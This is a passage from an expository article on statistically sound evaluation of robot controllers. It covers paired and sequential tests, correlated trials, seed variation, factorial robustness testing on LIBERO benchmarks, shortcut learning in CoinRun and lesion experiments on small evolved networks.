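| **A succeeds** | 28 | 2 |
| **A fails** | 10 | 10 |

A succeeds 30 times and B 38 times. A test that doesn't use the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.09. McNemar's test leaves out the 38 layouts on which both controllers succeeded or both failed, and uses only the other 12, of which B won 10 and A won 2. If the controllers were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any of these 12, and a split at least this uneven would have a probability of about 0.04. The same 100 trials now give a significant result because pairing removes the variation between easy and hard layouts.

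Abuelsamen calculates that 57 pairs of trials are enough to detect a 20-point difference in success rate with 80% power if one controller succeeds and the other fails on 30% of layouts. He had to assume the 30% because papers do not report it. If the layout made no difference to the outcome, controllers with success rates of 40% and 60% would have different outcomes on 52% of layouts. The comparison would then need about 100 pairs, so pairing would not reduce the number of trials.

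### Stopping early

Checking the results repeatedly and stopping as soon as one controller is significantly ahead raises the error rate of an ordinary significance test. If two controllers are equally good and the tester checks at five evenly spaced points, stopping at the first significant difference, the tester will wrongly declare a winner 14% of the time instead of 5%. With ten checks, this rises to 19%.

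Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. David Snyder and colleagues introduced one for yes/no results, called STEP, in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025). A follow-up by Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), *Beyond Binary Success*, presents N-SCORE, which also works with graded scores. It resembles a series of bets that B is better than A:

1. The tester starts with a stake X of 1.
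2. Before each pair of trials, a program chooses a number ξ between 0 and 1, using only the earlier results.
3. Each trial gets a score between 0 and 1, and the program multiplies X by 1 + ξ · (B's score − A's score).
4. If X reaches 20, the tester stops and concludes that B is better. If the trials run out first, there is no conclusion.

If B is no better than A, the difference in scores is zero or negative on average, so X does not grow on average, whatever value of ξ the program chooses. A theorem called Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of X ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester looks.

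For example, if ξ stays at 0.5 and success counts as 1 and failure as 0, X is multiplied by 1.5 when only B succeeds and by 0.5 when only A succeeds, and otherwise stays the same. If A never succeeds alone, B has to succeed alone eight times, since 1.5⁸ is about 26. If A succeeds alone once, B has to do so ten times. The real program adjusts ξ as the trials show how large the difference is.

A test that stops early tends to stop on a lucky streak, so the winner's measured success rate is probably too high. The ordinary Wilson interval doesn't account for this. Abuelsamen recommends using a confidence sequence instead, which gives a valid interval no matter when the tester stops.

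### Graded scores

Recording only whether each trial succeeded discards information about how much of the task the controller completed. The third pancake controller picked up both spatulas and flipped the pancake in all 23 trials, but usually failed to lift it onto the plate. If only full successes were counted, this controller would score slightly higher than one that froze at the start.

Snyder and colleagues applied several sequential tests to the recorded Toyota trials for five tasks in simulation and five on real robots. The graded score was the share of milestones the robot reached. WSR in the table is an older test that also accepts graded scores.

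| | Fixed number of trials | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, graded scores | WSR, graded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2,000 | 1,280 | 598 | 604 |
| Real robots | 500 | 376 | 286 | 260 |

The headline saving of up to 70% therefore comes from the simulated trials. On real robots, N-SCORE saved 43% of trials, and 24% compared with STEP. WSR needed slightly fewer real trials than N-SCORE, so on these data the benefit came more from grading and early stopping than from the new test. N-SCORE did much better than WSR in some other comparisons. On a simulated pendulum, for example, it needed 267 trials and WSR needed 677.

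The savings also depend on the baseline. Snyder and colleagues call the 50 real trials per task arbitrary. For setting a breakfast table, the sequential tests needed only 12 to 19 trials of each controller, because one of the two never completed the task. A shorter fixed test would also have shown the difference. For installing a brake rotor, none of the tests reached a decision within 50 trials.

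Graded scores also measure how far a robot gets, not just whether it succeeds. On two real tasks, slicing an apple and cleaning up litter, the tests found a difference in milestones but not in successes. An owner who wants a sliced apple may not care that one robot gets further before failing. The weight given to each milestone can also change the ranking, so testers should fix the weights before the trials.

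### When 50 trials are worth 17

All these calculations assume that trials are independent, but repeated trials on the same layout usually aren't. If the first attempt fails because the shirt lies in an awkward position, the second will probably fail too.

The correlation ρ between two trials on the same layout is 0 if one result does not help to predict the other, and 1 if they always agree. With m trials on each layout, n trials contain as much information about layouts in general as

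n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 10 layouts with 5 repeats each and ρ = 0.5, this is 50/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17. If the robot succeeds in 40 of these 50 trials, the interval is not 67% to 89%, as in the first table, but about 56% to 93%. It would have been better to run 50 different layouts once each.

For controller A in the shirt-folding test described earlier, a rough calculation gives a correlation above 0.5 between repeats of the same layout. Layout mattered less in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which retested trained controllers for a low-cost arm on the same ten object placements. The arm succeeded in 39 of the 56 retests where it had succeeded the first time, and in 23 of the 44 where it had failed. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18, part of which may reflect differences between the controllers rather than between the placements. At that correlation,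 50 trials made up of five repeats of each placement would give about as much information as 29 independent trials.

Repeats are still useful for measuring how consistently a robot handles one layout. If a factory will only ever use those ten layouts, the results don't need to generalise to others, so repeating the ten has no disadvantage.

The problem is worse when nobody resets the scene. In *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulator for industrial robots, the robots work for hours on one job after another. A crate that a robot knocks over in job 5 may still be in the way in job 40. *HolidayFactory 1.0* therefore recommends either allowing for the dependence between jobs or treating each run as a single observation, so that ten runs of 100 jobs would count as ten observations, not a thousand. The usual statistical corrections can be unreliable with so few runs, and the developers don't yet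 know how many runs they need, because they have not compared any controllers on these tasks. Sequential tests do not solve this problem, because they also assume independent trials.

### Comparing many controllers

Kress-Gazit and colleagues had six controllers for pushing the bowl, which makes 15 pairs. If all six were equally good and a tester compared every pair at the 5% significance level, the tester would find 0.75 false differences on average and would have more than a one-in-three chance of finding at least one.

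The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 15 comparisons, the p-value for each pair has to be below 0.05/15, or about 0.003. This keeps the probability of finding any false difference below 5%, but the number of trials needed to tell a 70% success rate from an 80% one rises from about 290 to about 530 for each controller. Testers can reduce the number of trials by deciding in advance which comparisons matter. If they only want to know whether any of five new controllers beats the old one, they need 5 comparisons instead of 15.

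Snyder and colleagues used the correction when they ranked four controllers with data from RoboArena. N-SCORE separated all six pairs with a total of 1,419 trials. WSR used 1,881 trials and still could not separate two of the controllers.

Picking the best of several scores causes the same problem even without a significance test. Suppose six versions of a controller all have a true success rate of 70%, and a developer tests each one 20 times. The best of the six will score about 83% on average, so a developer who publishes only that score will overstate the success rate by about 13 points on average without altering any results. Retesting the chosen version in new trials removes the bias.

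### One trained copy or a training method

A developer cannot show that a new training method is better than an old one by testing one controller from each, even with 1,000 trials per controller, because training involves chance. The starting weights and the order in which the training program goes through the data are often random. A number called the seed determines these random choices, so two runs that differ only in their seed produce different sets of weights.

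Peter Henderson and colleagues made this problem widely known in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018). They trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same method and settings, changing only the random seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages differed so much that a reader could have taken them for the results of two different methods.

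Copies of a controller trained on the same data can behave differently. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) trained SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, four times on the same 200 demonstrations and ran each copy ten times on a real arm. With three of the copies, the arm started to move in only 2, 3 and 6 of the ten trials, and with the fourth it started in all ten. A developer who had trained only the fourth copy would not have known that the arm could fail to start. The usual check on recorded data would not have revealed the problem either, because the copies' errors in predicting a demonstrator's commands differed by only about 1%. The evidence is not overwhelming. The p-value for the differences between SmolVLA copies was 0.04, and for ACT, another type of controller in the same study, the differences were within what chance would produce (p = 0.11).

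Other recent studies, mostly in simulation, found less variation. *HIVE-Bench* (2026) compared four image-processing networks by training a controller with each one three times. Each network's success rate had a standard deviation of between 0.2 and 1.7 points across its three runs, and the four networks ranked in the same order every time. If they had been equally good, the chance of getting the same order three times would have been 1 in 576. The individual averages are less certain. The best network's three runs succeeded in 28.2%, 32.3% and 29.1% of trials, for an average of 29.9% with a 95% interval of about 5 points either way. The interval is this wide partly because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Abuelsamen suggests that developers with three runs report the range of results and not present it as a confidence interval.

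*WorldToken* (2026) trained 25 versions of a controller twice each. The two success rates typically differed by less than 2% of their average, but by as much as 25% in the most extreme case. Three tests of one copy on the same starting situations typically varied by about 3%, so test noise alone could explain most of the small differences between training runs. Noise alone probably doesn't explain the 25% difference, because repeated tests of a single copy never varied by more than 14%.

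Running more trials of one copy measures that copy more precisely but does not show how other copies would do. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) makes this distinction. It reports three training runs on a cylinder pick-and-place task, with success rates between 82.5% and 92.5% in 40 trials each. That spread is no larger than one would expect from testing a single copy three times, with 40 trials each time.

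If the true success rates of different copies have a standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average over k copies and N trials in total is roughly

√(σ²/k + p(1 − p)/N)

If σ = 10 points and p = 70%, the standard error is 10.1 points with 1,000 trials of one copy and 6.4 points with 20 trials of each of five copies. The second plan gives a better estimate of what the training method achieves with a tenth of the trials, but it requires training five times, which is expensive for a model with billions of weights. Repeated training is much easier for small controllers in simulation, where *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports three training runs with 500 trials each on every set of ten tasks, and gives the variation between runs separately from the uncertainty due to the number of trials.

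A buyer who will receive an exact copy of the tested weights can ignore the other training runs, but should still ask how the developer chose that copy. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes robots that learned in simulation to push a peg into a hole. Some training runs produced controllers that turned the peg by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This worked in simulation but often failed on the real robot, where the timing was less exact. The researchers therefore trained several controllers, added random errors to their commands in simulation, and kept the one that performed best. This choice agreed well with performance on the real robot. The real robot's success rate is therefore a result of training several controllers and selecting one, and somebody who follows the same recipe but trains only once may get a controller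 that drops the peg.

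## Finding out which conditions the behaviour depends on

A robot that loads 90% of glasses in the test kitchen may load far fewer after its owner replaces the lamp, and no number of trials under the old lamp will reveal this. A tester can measure the lamp's effect by keeping the controller's weights fixed and comparing trials under each lamp, using matched layouts in random order. Because the tester decides which trials get the new lamp, a clear difference must come from the lamp. Recordings from everyday use are weaker evidence. If a robot breaks more glasses in the evening, the cause may be the dim light, or it may be that glasses are greasier after dinner than after breakfast.

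### When one change at a time misleads

Suppose a tester gets these invented success rates:

| | Camera in its usual place | Camera moved |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual light** | 90% | 80% |
| **New light** | 85% | 20% |

Somebody who changes one thing at a time never fills in the last cell. They see that the new light costs 5 points and the moved camera 10, and expect 75% with both. The real figure is 20%. Statisticians call the gap an interaction:

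interaction = both changes − light only − camera only + neither = 20 − 85 − 80 + 90 = −55 points

A robot can fail when two conditions change together, even if it still works after either change alone. This can happen if it has two ways of finding a glass, for example by its shadow and by its usual position in the picture. New light alters the shadow, and moving the camera alters the position. After one change the robot can still use the other cue, but after both it can use neither.

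### Several factors in one experiment

A factorial design tests every combination of the factors. With two settings each, two factors have 4 combinations and six have 2⁶ = 64. This need not take more trials than changing one factor at a time, because every trial provides information about every factor. Suppose a tester has time for 320 trials and runs 5 in each of the 64 combinations. The effect of light is the success rate in the 160 trials with new light minus the rate in the other 160. Regrouping the same trials by another factor gives that factor's effect. Changing one factor at a time would split the 320 trials among seven conditions, with about 46 in each. If the robot succeeds about half the time, the standard error of an effect is 5.6 percentage points with the factorial design and 10.4 when changing one factor at a time.

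An effect calculated this way is a main effect, an average over the settings of the other factors. In the table above, new light lowers performance by 5 points with the camera in its usual place and by 60 points with the camera moved. Its main effect is −32.5 points, which is wrong for both camera positions, so testers should look at the interactions before they quote a main effect. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many trials.

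On a real robot, setting up a new combination may take longer than running a trial in it. A fractional design uses only some of the combinations. Let each factor be +1 if the tester changes it and −1 if not, and call the factors A (light), B (camera), C, D (the robot's starting position), E (extra objects) and F (wording of the instruction). The tester runs all 16 combinations of A, B, C and D, and sets the other two factors by the rules

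E = A × B × C and F = B × C × D

Each factor is then +1 in 8 of the 16 combinations, and no main effect is mixed up with another main effect or with an interaction between two factors. But some of these interactions are mixed up with each other. Since C × C = 1, C × E equals A × B in all 16 combinations, so an interaction that appears in the results could be between light and camera or between background and extra objects. The 15 pairs of factors fall into seven such groups, and the tester needs further combinations to find out which pair in a group is responsible. The main effects are also reliable only if interactions among three factors are small, because E is the product of A, B and C.

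Testing only two settings is crude for a factor like camera position, which can vary continuously. *RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) runs controllers in many simulated scenes with different settings and trains a network to estimate which settings are associated with success. If a program draws the settings independently and at random, a strong association is good evidence that the setting matters. But if objects were also farther away in the more cluttered scenes, the analysis could not separate the effect of clutter from that of distance.

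### Which changes do the most harm?

Many studies of vision-language-action models use LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups of ten. In one task, the robot picks up a bottle of salad dressing and puts it in a basket. Several models succeed in over 95% of trials. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the objects in the test scenes are shifted from their training positions by amounts too small to notice, so a robot can score well by repeating memorised motions.

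Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models while changing seven factors one at a time. The table gives success rates for four of the models. The second is a version of the first trained with only the outside camera, without the one on the robot's wrist.

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | The same without wrist camera | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | 95.3% | 94.2% | 95.2% |
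| Outside camera moved | 59.7% | 16.8% | 15.8% | 4.3% |
| Robot starts in another position | 37.2% | 43.7% | 6.6% | 50.3% |
| Objects added or moved | 77.1% | 72.3% | 70.4% | 34.3% |
| Blurred or foggy picture | 76.7% | 51.4% | 79.4% | 25.3% |
| Instruction reworded | 81.5% | 73.2% | 61.0% | 71.8% |
| Different light | 85.8% | 68.2% | 79.6% | 59.1% |
| Different background | 92.4% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 80.0% |

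The wrist camera accounts for much of OpenVLA-OFT's resilience. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the outside camera's picture, three models that also had a wrist camera still succeeded in 43% to 67% of trials. When they blacked out both pictures, success fell almost to zero.

The table suggests that camera position matters more than background, but the two changes can't be measured in a common unit. The camera moved by 15 to 75 degrees or up to twice as far away, and a smaller movement might have reduced performance less than an unusual tablecloth. *RoboSeed* (2026) therefore warns that the factor categories differ in difficulty and that comparing them does not establish causes. Fei and colleagues also excluded scenes that most models could handle, so scores on the final benchmark are lower than they would be for randomly chosen changes.

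Newer models do better overall but have different weaknesses, so a buyer cannot infer a new controller's weaknesses from those of an older one. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% on the final benchmark, where the best of the original ten scored 69.6%. Its model succeeds in 96.2% of trials with a changed starting position, the change that lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate most, but in only 60.9% with a moved camera and 58.4% with a changed layout. The model in *RoboSeed* succeeds less often with a changed starting position (60.8%) than with a moved camera (65.7%). The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) succeeds in 9.8% of trials with a moved camera.

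Training data explains some of these differences. Fei and colleagues further trained one version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 recordings with varied cameras, lighting, backgrounds, objects, wording and image noise. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The new recordings did not vary the robot's starting position, and success when that position changed rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera result is less impressive than it looks, because the training angles were within 5 degrees of the test angles.

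Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-MOR*, tested seven models with 22 changes, each at three strengths. They ran 93,800 trials and compared each changed trial with an unchanged one on the same task. Covering part of the camera picture did the most harm, and the models then kept on average 33% of their normal success rate. They kept 39% with errors in the reported position of the gripper and 48% with delayed commands. Adding an irrelevant object did the least harm, and they kept 78%. The effects varied widely between models. With motion blur, one model kept 2% of its normal success rate and another kept 69%.

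Testing three strengths of blur helps show how a controller fails. OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5% of its normal success rate with mild blur, 28.6% with medium blur and 2.2% with strong blur, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three strengths. TBD-VLA's similar results may mean that even slight blur is harmful and more blur makes no difference, or that something else about the changed trials lowers success. Running the blurring program with its strength set to zero would distinguish these explanations.

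Nearly all these results come from simulation, as do the Toyota study's results under changed conditions. Few researchers have varied this many factors on real robots.

### How bad are combinations in practice?

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with six of the changes singly and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials each. They concluded that combined changes do more harm than their separate effects would suggest. Whether this is true depends on how one expects separate effects to combine. We can add the losses, as in the invented example, or multiply the shares of success that remain. The invented example gives about 75% either way, but with larger losses the two rules disagree:

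| Pair of changes | Expected by adding | Expected by multiplying | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background and camera | 46.0% | 50.6% | 37.7% |
| Light and image noise | 56.5% | 60.5% | 54.0% |
| Objects and starting position | 13.8% | 28.9% | 24.4% |
| Camera and starting position | −0.7% | 23.1% | 19.1% |

These expected success rates are calculated from the single-change rates in the pair test and the 97.1% success rate with no changes in the main test. All 15 pairs had lower success rates than multiplying gives, but only 7 had lower rates than adding gives. For the last pair, adding gives an impossible negative success rate. Fei and colleagues' formula amounts to multiplying, so their conclusion holds under that rule.

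By the same rule, no pair fell short by more than 13 points. Single changes were therefore a fair guide to pairs for this controller, and no interaction was as large as the 55-point one in the invented example. However, the tests covered only one controller and six factors, and they did not include three or more changes at once, which a robot faces when it moves to a new house.

### Do the robots follow their instructions?

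Rewording the instruction did less harm than most other changes. The models might understand language well, but a controller that ignored its instructions would also be unaffected by new wording. To find out, researchers removed the instruction altogether. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, report these success rates:

| Controller | With instruction | Without instruction | Without instruction, ten tasks in one scene |
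|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 69.1% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 51.7% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 18.5% | 3.4% |

In most LIBERO tasks, what the robot should do can be inferred from the scene, so OpenVLA-OFT often succeeds without an instruction. The last column covers ten tasks that share a scene and can be told apart only by the instruction. A robot that always did the same task would score 10% on these.

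*LangForce* (2026) went further and trained a model without instructions. The model succeeded in 44.6% of trials over 24 tasks from another benchmark, compared with 47.8% for a model trained and tested with instructions. High scores on such benchmarks are therefore poor evidence that a robot follows instructions.

*APT* (2026) explains mathematically why training can produce this. Write v for the picture, ℓ for the instruction and a for the demonstrator's action, and let H stand for uncertainty, measured in bits. Then

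0 ≤ H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Once the picture v is known, the instruction ℓ can add at most H(ℓ | v) bits of information about the action, where H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the picture. If each scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is 0, and a network that ignores the instruction can imitate the demonstrators just as well as one that uses it. If a second instruction occurs in 1% of the recordings of a scene, the instruction can add at most 0.08 bits. With ten equally common instructions for one scene, it can add up to 3.3 bits, so ignoring it can make the network's predictions much worse.

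A blank instruction is unlike anything in training, so it may confuse a controller that normally does use the text. Giving the robot a different instruction that it could carry out in the same scene is a better test. When Fang and colleagues did this, π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the scene's original task in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. In one group of scenes they then removed the object that the original task involved. Average success on the new instructions doubled from 20% to 40%, which suggests that this object had been drawing the arm away. (A less crowded table may also have helped.)

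Fang and colleagues used the same comparison to correct the problem. At each step, their program computes the robot's commands with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference. In tests on a real robot, a version that used a separately trained network to compute the commands without the instruction improved task success by 17.2% on average.

A robot that goes to the wrong object may not be ignoring the instruction. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used two tests to distinguish three possible explanations. They moved the requested object in one test and requested a different object in an unchanged scene in the other. They recorded where the gripper first closed.

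| What determines where the arm goes | If the object has moved | If the instruction names another object |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | The object's old place | The place for the scene's original task |
| A place remembered for each instruction | The object's old place | Where the other object stood in training |
| Seeing the named object | The object's new place | Where the other object is now |

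With the object moved, five of the six models almost always sent the gripper to the old place. The sixth, π0.5, usually did so too but reached the object in 42 of 200 trials. This test alone could not show whether the scene or a remembered place was responsible, but the other test could. When asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to the place for the original task, while π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 went to where the newly requested object had stood in training. The claim that these models ignore language is therefore roughly right for the first three in these scenes, but wrong for the others, which use the instruction to pick a familiar place. Success rates would not have shown this difference, because closing the gripper in either wrong place counts as a failure.

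A controller can be sensitive to the text of an instruction even if it makes little use of the meaning. OpenVLA-OFT often succeeds with no instruction, but when Chen and colleagues added competing text to the instruction, it kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate. Most of the other models kept over 60%.

### Cues that always occur together

In LIBERO's training data, the salad dressing is always in nearly the same place, so a controller can succeed either by recognising the bottle or by reaching for that place. Researchers call the second method a shortcut because it relies on a cue that coincides with the intended one in training but may not do so later. Trials with the bottle in its usual place cannot show which method the controller uses, however many are run, so the tester has to separate the cues. Zhou and colleagues did this by removing the bottle. The robot still reached for the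 place where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper.

The best-known case comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to measure how well controllers cope with unfamiliar levels. A program generates as many levels as researchers want, but it always puts the coin at the far right. A controller that goes to the coin therefore gets the same score as one that simply runs right.

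In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a controller on video game levels where the coin was always at the end, then tested it with the coin in random places. It still dodged the obstacles, but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They distinguish this from a loss of skill, where the character would have died or got stuck.

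A controller that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often their controller would have touched an invisible coin. It touched the visible coin more often than that, so the coin did have some influence. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, the conventionally trained controller got the coin in 59% of levels, while a baseline controller got it in 55.5%. The trained controller also carried on to the right after missing the coin. Without the baseline, its 59% could be mistaken for moderate success at finding coins.

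The controller might have learned to go to the wall rather than to run right, because the coin stood next to a wall in training. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The character ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The researchers also trained a controller to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Following colour or shape would have earned the same score in training, because the target was always a yellow line.

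A little variation in training can be enough to keep a controller from learning a shortcut. In Langosco and colleagues' experiments, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that a controller trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained a controller in mazes with the target near the upper right corner, they had to enlarge the region where the target could appear a lot before the controller stopped heading for the corner. Developers therefore have to test how much variation each case needs.

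### Factors nobody thought of

A well-run comparison shows that a controller's behaviour depends on a factor, within the range and in the scenes that the tester used. It does not show how the network produces that dependence. For example, π0 and π0.5 both usually reach for an object's old position after it has been moved, but when Zhang and colleagues examined the networks, they found that only π0.5 still located the object in the picture. The comparison also provides no evidence about factors that the tester did not vary.

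The most serious limit is that experimenters can test only the factors they think of. CoinRun's designers wanted to measure generalisation and varied almost everything about the levels except which side the coin was on. Fei and colleagues drew on earlier benchmarks to list seven factors with 21 subdivisions, but left out covered pictures, errors in the reported gripper position and delayed commands. A year later, Chen and colleagues found that all three were among the most harmful changes they tested.

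If the trials ran in random order, an unlisted factor such as a draught does not invalidate the measured effects. But those effects may differ in a room where that factor has another value, for the same reason that new light in the invented example did far more harm once the camera had moved.

Testers can make their lists less dependent on guesswork. They can check the training data for anything that never varied, because it could be part of a shortcut. If all the demonstrations took place on a white table, the colour of the table belongs on the list. Failures in use suggest other factors, though not always clearly, as with the shirt-folding robot that stopped working after researchers rearranged the laboratory. Computers can also search for harmful conditions, but only among the settings they are allowed to change.

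The tester can check the list as a whole by running trials in unfamiliar places. Suppose the measured effects of light, camera position and clutter predict that the robot will succeed in 70% of trials in a set of new homes, but it succeeds in 40%. If there were enough trials to rule out chance, either the factors interact more strongly than the tester assumed or something important is missing from the list. The tester can then bring the laboratory's lamp, table and objects into one of the homes, one at a time and in combination, until the success rate recovers.

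## Experiments inside the network

Moving an object and watching where the arm goes can show that a robot reaches for a remembered place, but not how its network produces the movement. Anyone with the weights can also experiment on the network itself, by recording and changing its intermediate numbers while the robot works.

The number that a unit puts out at a given moment is called its activity. Researchers use it in four ways, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

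| Method | What researchers do | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Log the activity and compare it with what the robot was doing | The activity accompanies the behaviour |
| Probing | Fit a simple formula that predicts something, such as a mug's position, from the activity | The network contains information about it |
| Lesion, or ablation | Switch off part of the network and run new trials | The behaviour needs that part |
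| Setting activity | Give part of the network chosen values and see whether the behaviour follows | That part can bring about the behaviour |

Suppose a robot's turning command is always 2a, where a is the activity of one unit. Another unit, b, is active whenever the instruction mentions a mug, but nothing else in the network uses it. Recording and probing would both find information about the instruction in b, although b has no effect on the robot. Lesioning b would reveal this, because the robot would turn exactly as before.

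Lesions can mislead too. If two units carry the same signal and either is enough, switching off one changes nothing, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it plays no part. It is also easy to conclude that a stage is specific to one task when the robot needs it for every task. For example, switching off the first stage that processes camera pictures stops a robot from loading glasses, but it also stops the robot from doing anything else.

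Setting activity tests the more specific prediction that raising a by 1 should raise the turning command by 2. The values should be ones that occur in normal operation, because extreme values can disrupt any network. The method reveals little if the chosen numbers feed almost directly into the motors, since changing them will then change the robot's movement regardless.

### Two controllers that find the centre

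In *Analysis of Evolved Sensory-Motor Controllers* (1992), Cliff, Husbands and Harvey worked out how two small networks drive a simulated robot. The robot had two driven wheels, six touch sensors and two light sensors, or eyes. It moved in a circular arena with black walls and a white floor and ceiling. Artificial evolution produced both the controllers and the direction in which each eye pointed. A controller scored higher the longer it kept the robot near the centre, and only its worst score from eight tests counted.

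The two controllers analysed, C1 and C2, were the best from the two most successful of eight separate populations, each run for 100 generations. Both drive the robot from the edge to the centre and keep it there. C1 then spins it on the spot, while C2, which drives it backwards, steers it in tight circles.

C1 has 15 units, and how it works is not clear from its wiring diagram. Cliff and colleagues first excluded the units that could not affect steering by sight. One had no outgoing connections, and others stayed idle throughout the recorded runs or only dealt with collisions. The recorded activity of the remaining 11 units was still hard to interpret because each unit added random noise to its output. The researchers then switched off this internal noise, which nobody can do in an animal. The robot performed about as well as before, and the recordings now showed distinct phases.

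Unit 2 turned out to work as a switch. While it is active, it blocks unit 12:

| Situation | Light reaching the eyes | Unit 2 | Unit 12 | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start near the wall | High | Active | Blocked | Tight turn, driven by unit 11 |
| Robot has turned towards the dark wall | Low | Inactive | Briefly active, switches on units 13 and 14 | Turn in the other direction |
| Robot has turned away from the wall | High | Active | Blocked, but unit 13 keeps itself on | Wide turn towards the centre |
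| At the centre | Low | Inactive | Active, switches on unit 14 | Spin on the spot |

The light level drops at the centre because the dark walls fill more of the robot's view there. Unit 2 was originally an input for a touch sensor, so a label on the diagram would have suggested the wrong function. Cliff and colleagues worked out its role from the wiring and the recordings, without forcing it on or off. Holding unit 2 off would test their explanation more directly. If they are right, the robot should then spin wherever it is.

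C2's eyes point 60 degrees to either side, while C1's point only 6 degrees from straight ahead. C2's left eye feeds a unit that can only block other units, and only when that unit's input exceeds a threshold. The input never got that high in the recordings, so the robot steered by its right eye alone. When enough light reaches the right eye, unit 1 blocks unit 15 and the robot turns tightly. Away from the centre, the turn soon reduces the light reaching that eye, so the blocking ends and the robot drives straight on. Near the centre, the light stays bright enough to keep the robot circling.

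Comparing the robots' scores or paths would not have revealed these differences. But covering the left eye might well disturb C1, which uses both eyes, and would not affect C2 in such runs. Two controllers that have behaved alike in every trial can therefore respond quite differently to a new change.

Both controllers also depend on the height of the walls relative to the width of the floor. In an invented arena 4 m across with walls 1 m high, an eye at the centre and at half the height of the wall sees the wall across a vertical angle of 2 · arctan(0.5/2), or 28 degrees. If the floor is 8 m across, the angle is only 14 degrees. More light then reaches the eye at the centre, so unit 2 may stay active there and C1 may drive on without spinning. Trials in the original arena would never reveal this weakness. Someone who ran only those trials might even conclude that C1 is very robust, because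 it still found the centre with eight times as much internal noise as during its evolution.

### When every unit seems to matter

With more units and more connections between them, it becomes harder to give each unit a role. Randall Beer, who studies simulated animals with small networks, therefore analysed how the activity of a whole network changes over time, together with the body and its surroundings. In his networks, the activity y of each unit follows

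τ · dy/dt = −y + weighted outputs of other units + sensor input

Each unit's activity moves towards a level determined by its inputs, and the time constant τ sets how slowly it moves. Researchers look for states in which the network settles and for moments when a small difference in activity leads to different behaviour. Exact analysis is difficult for networks with more than two units.

In one of Beer's tasks, a simulated agent moves left or right to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds. Fitzpatrick, in *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, evolved an agent for this task with seven sensors and five units that are all connected to each other. He first tested the agent from outside the network by swapping the shape during the fall. The agent responded to the new shape only if the swap came early enough, so the network must distinguish the shapes during a limited period.

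Beer had speculated that such agents might distinguish smooth shapes from pointed ones. Fitzpatrick noticed that the circles were 30 units wide and the diamonds were 42.4 units wide (30 × √2). When he enlarged a circle to 42.4, the agent avoided it, and when he shrank a diamond to a width of 30, the agent caught it. Every agent he evolved for Beer's version of the task used width as the cue.

He then found that the activity of each of the five units correlated with the object's width. Someone who only recorded or probed the network could have mistaken any of them for a width detector. So he made a brief, sudden change to each unit's activity at various moments as a diamond fell. For three units, the change had little effect at any time. For the other two, a change during a short period made the agent behave as if the diamond were a circle.

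The biggest differences in activity between circles and diamonds came later and resulted from the agent's behaviour. By then it was either close to the object or far from it, and its sensors responded accordingly. The same can happen in any closed loop. If a unit in a robot arm's controller is active in every failed trial, it may be causing the failures or only responding to an empty gripper.

### A simulated rat and a four-legged robot

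*Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent* (Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues, 2020) applied these methods to a much larger network. It controlled a simulated rat with a camera on its head and a body that could move in 38 independent ways. The rat learned four tasks, such as jumping over gaps and touching a ball twice, 0.8 seconds apart. One part of the network, the core, learned to predict future rewards. The movement layers received the core's output and produced the commands.

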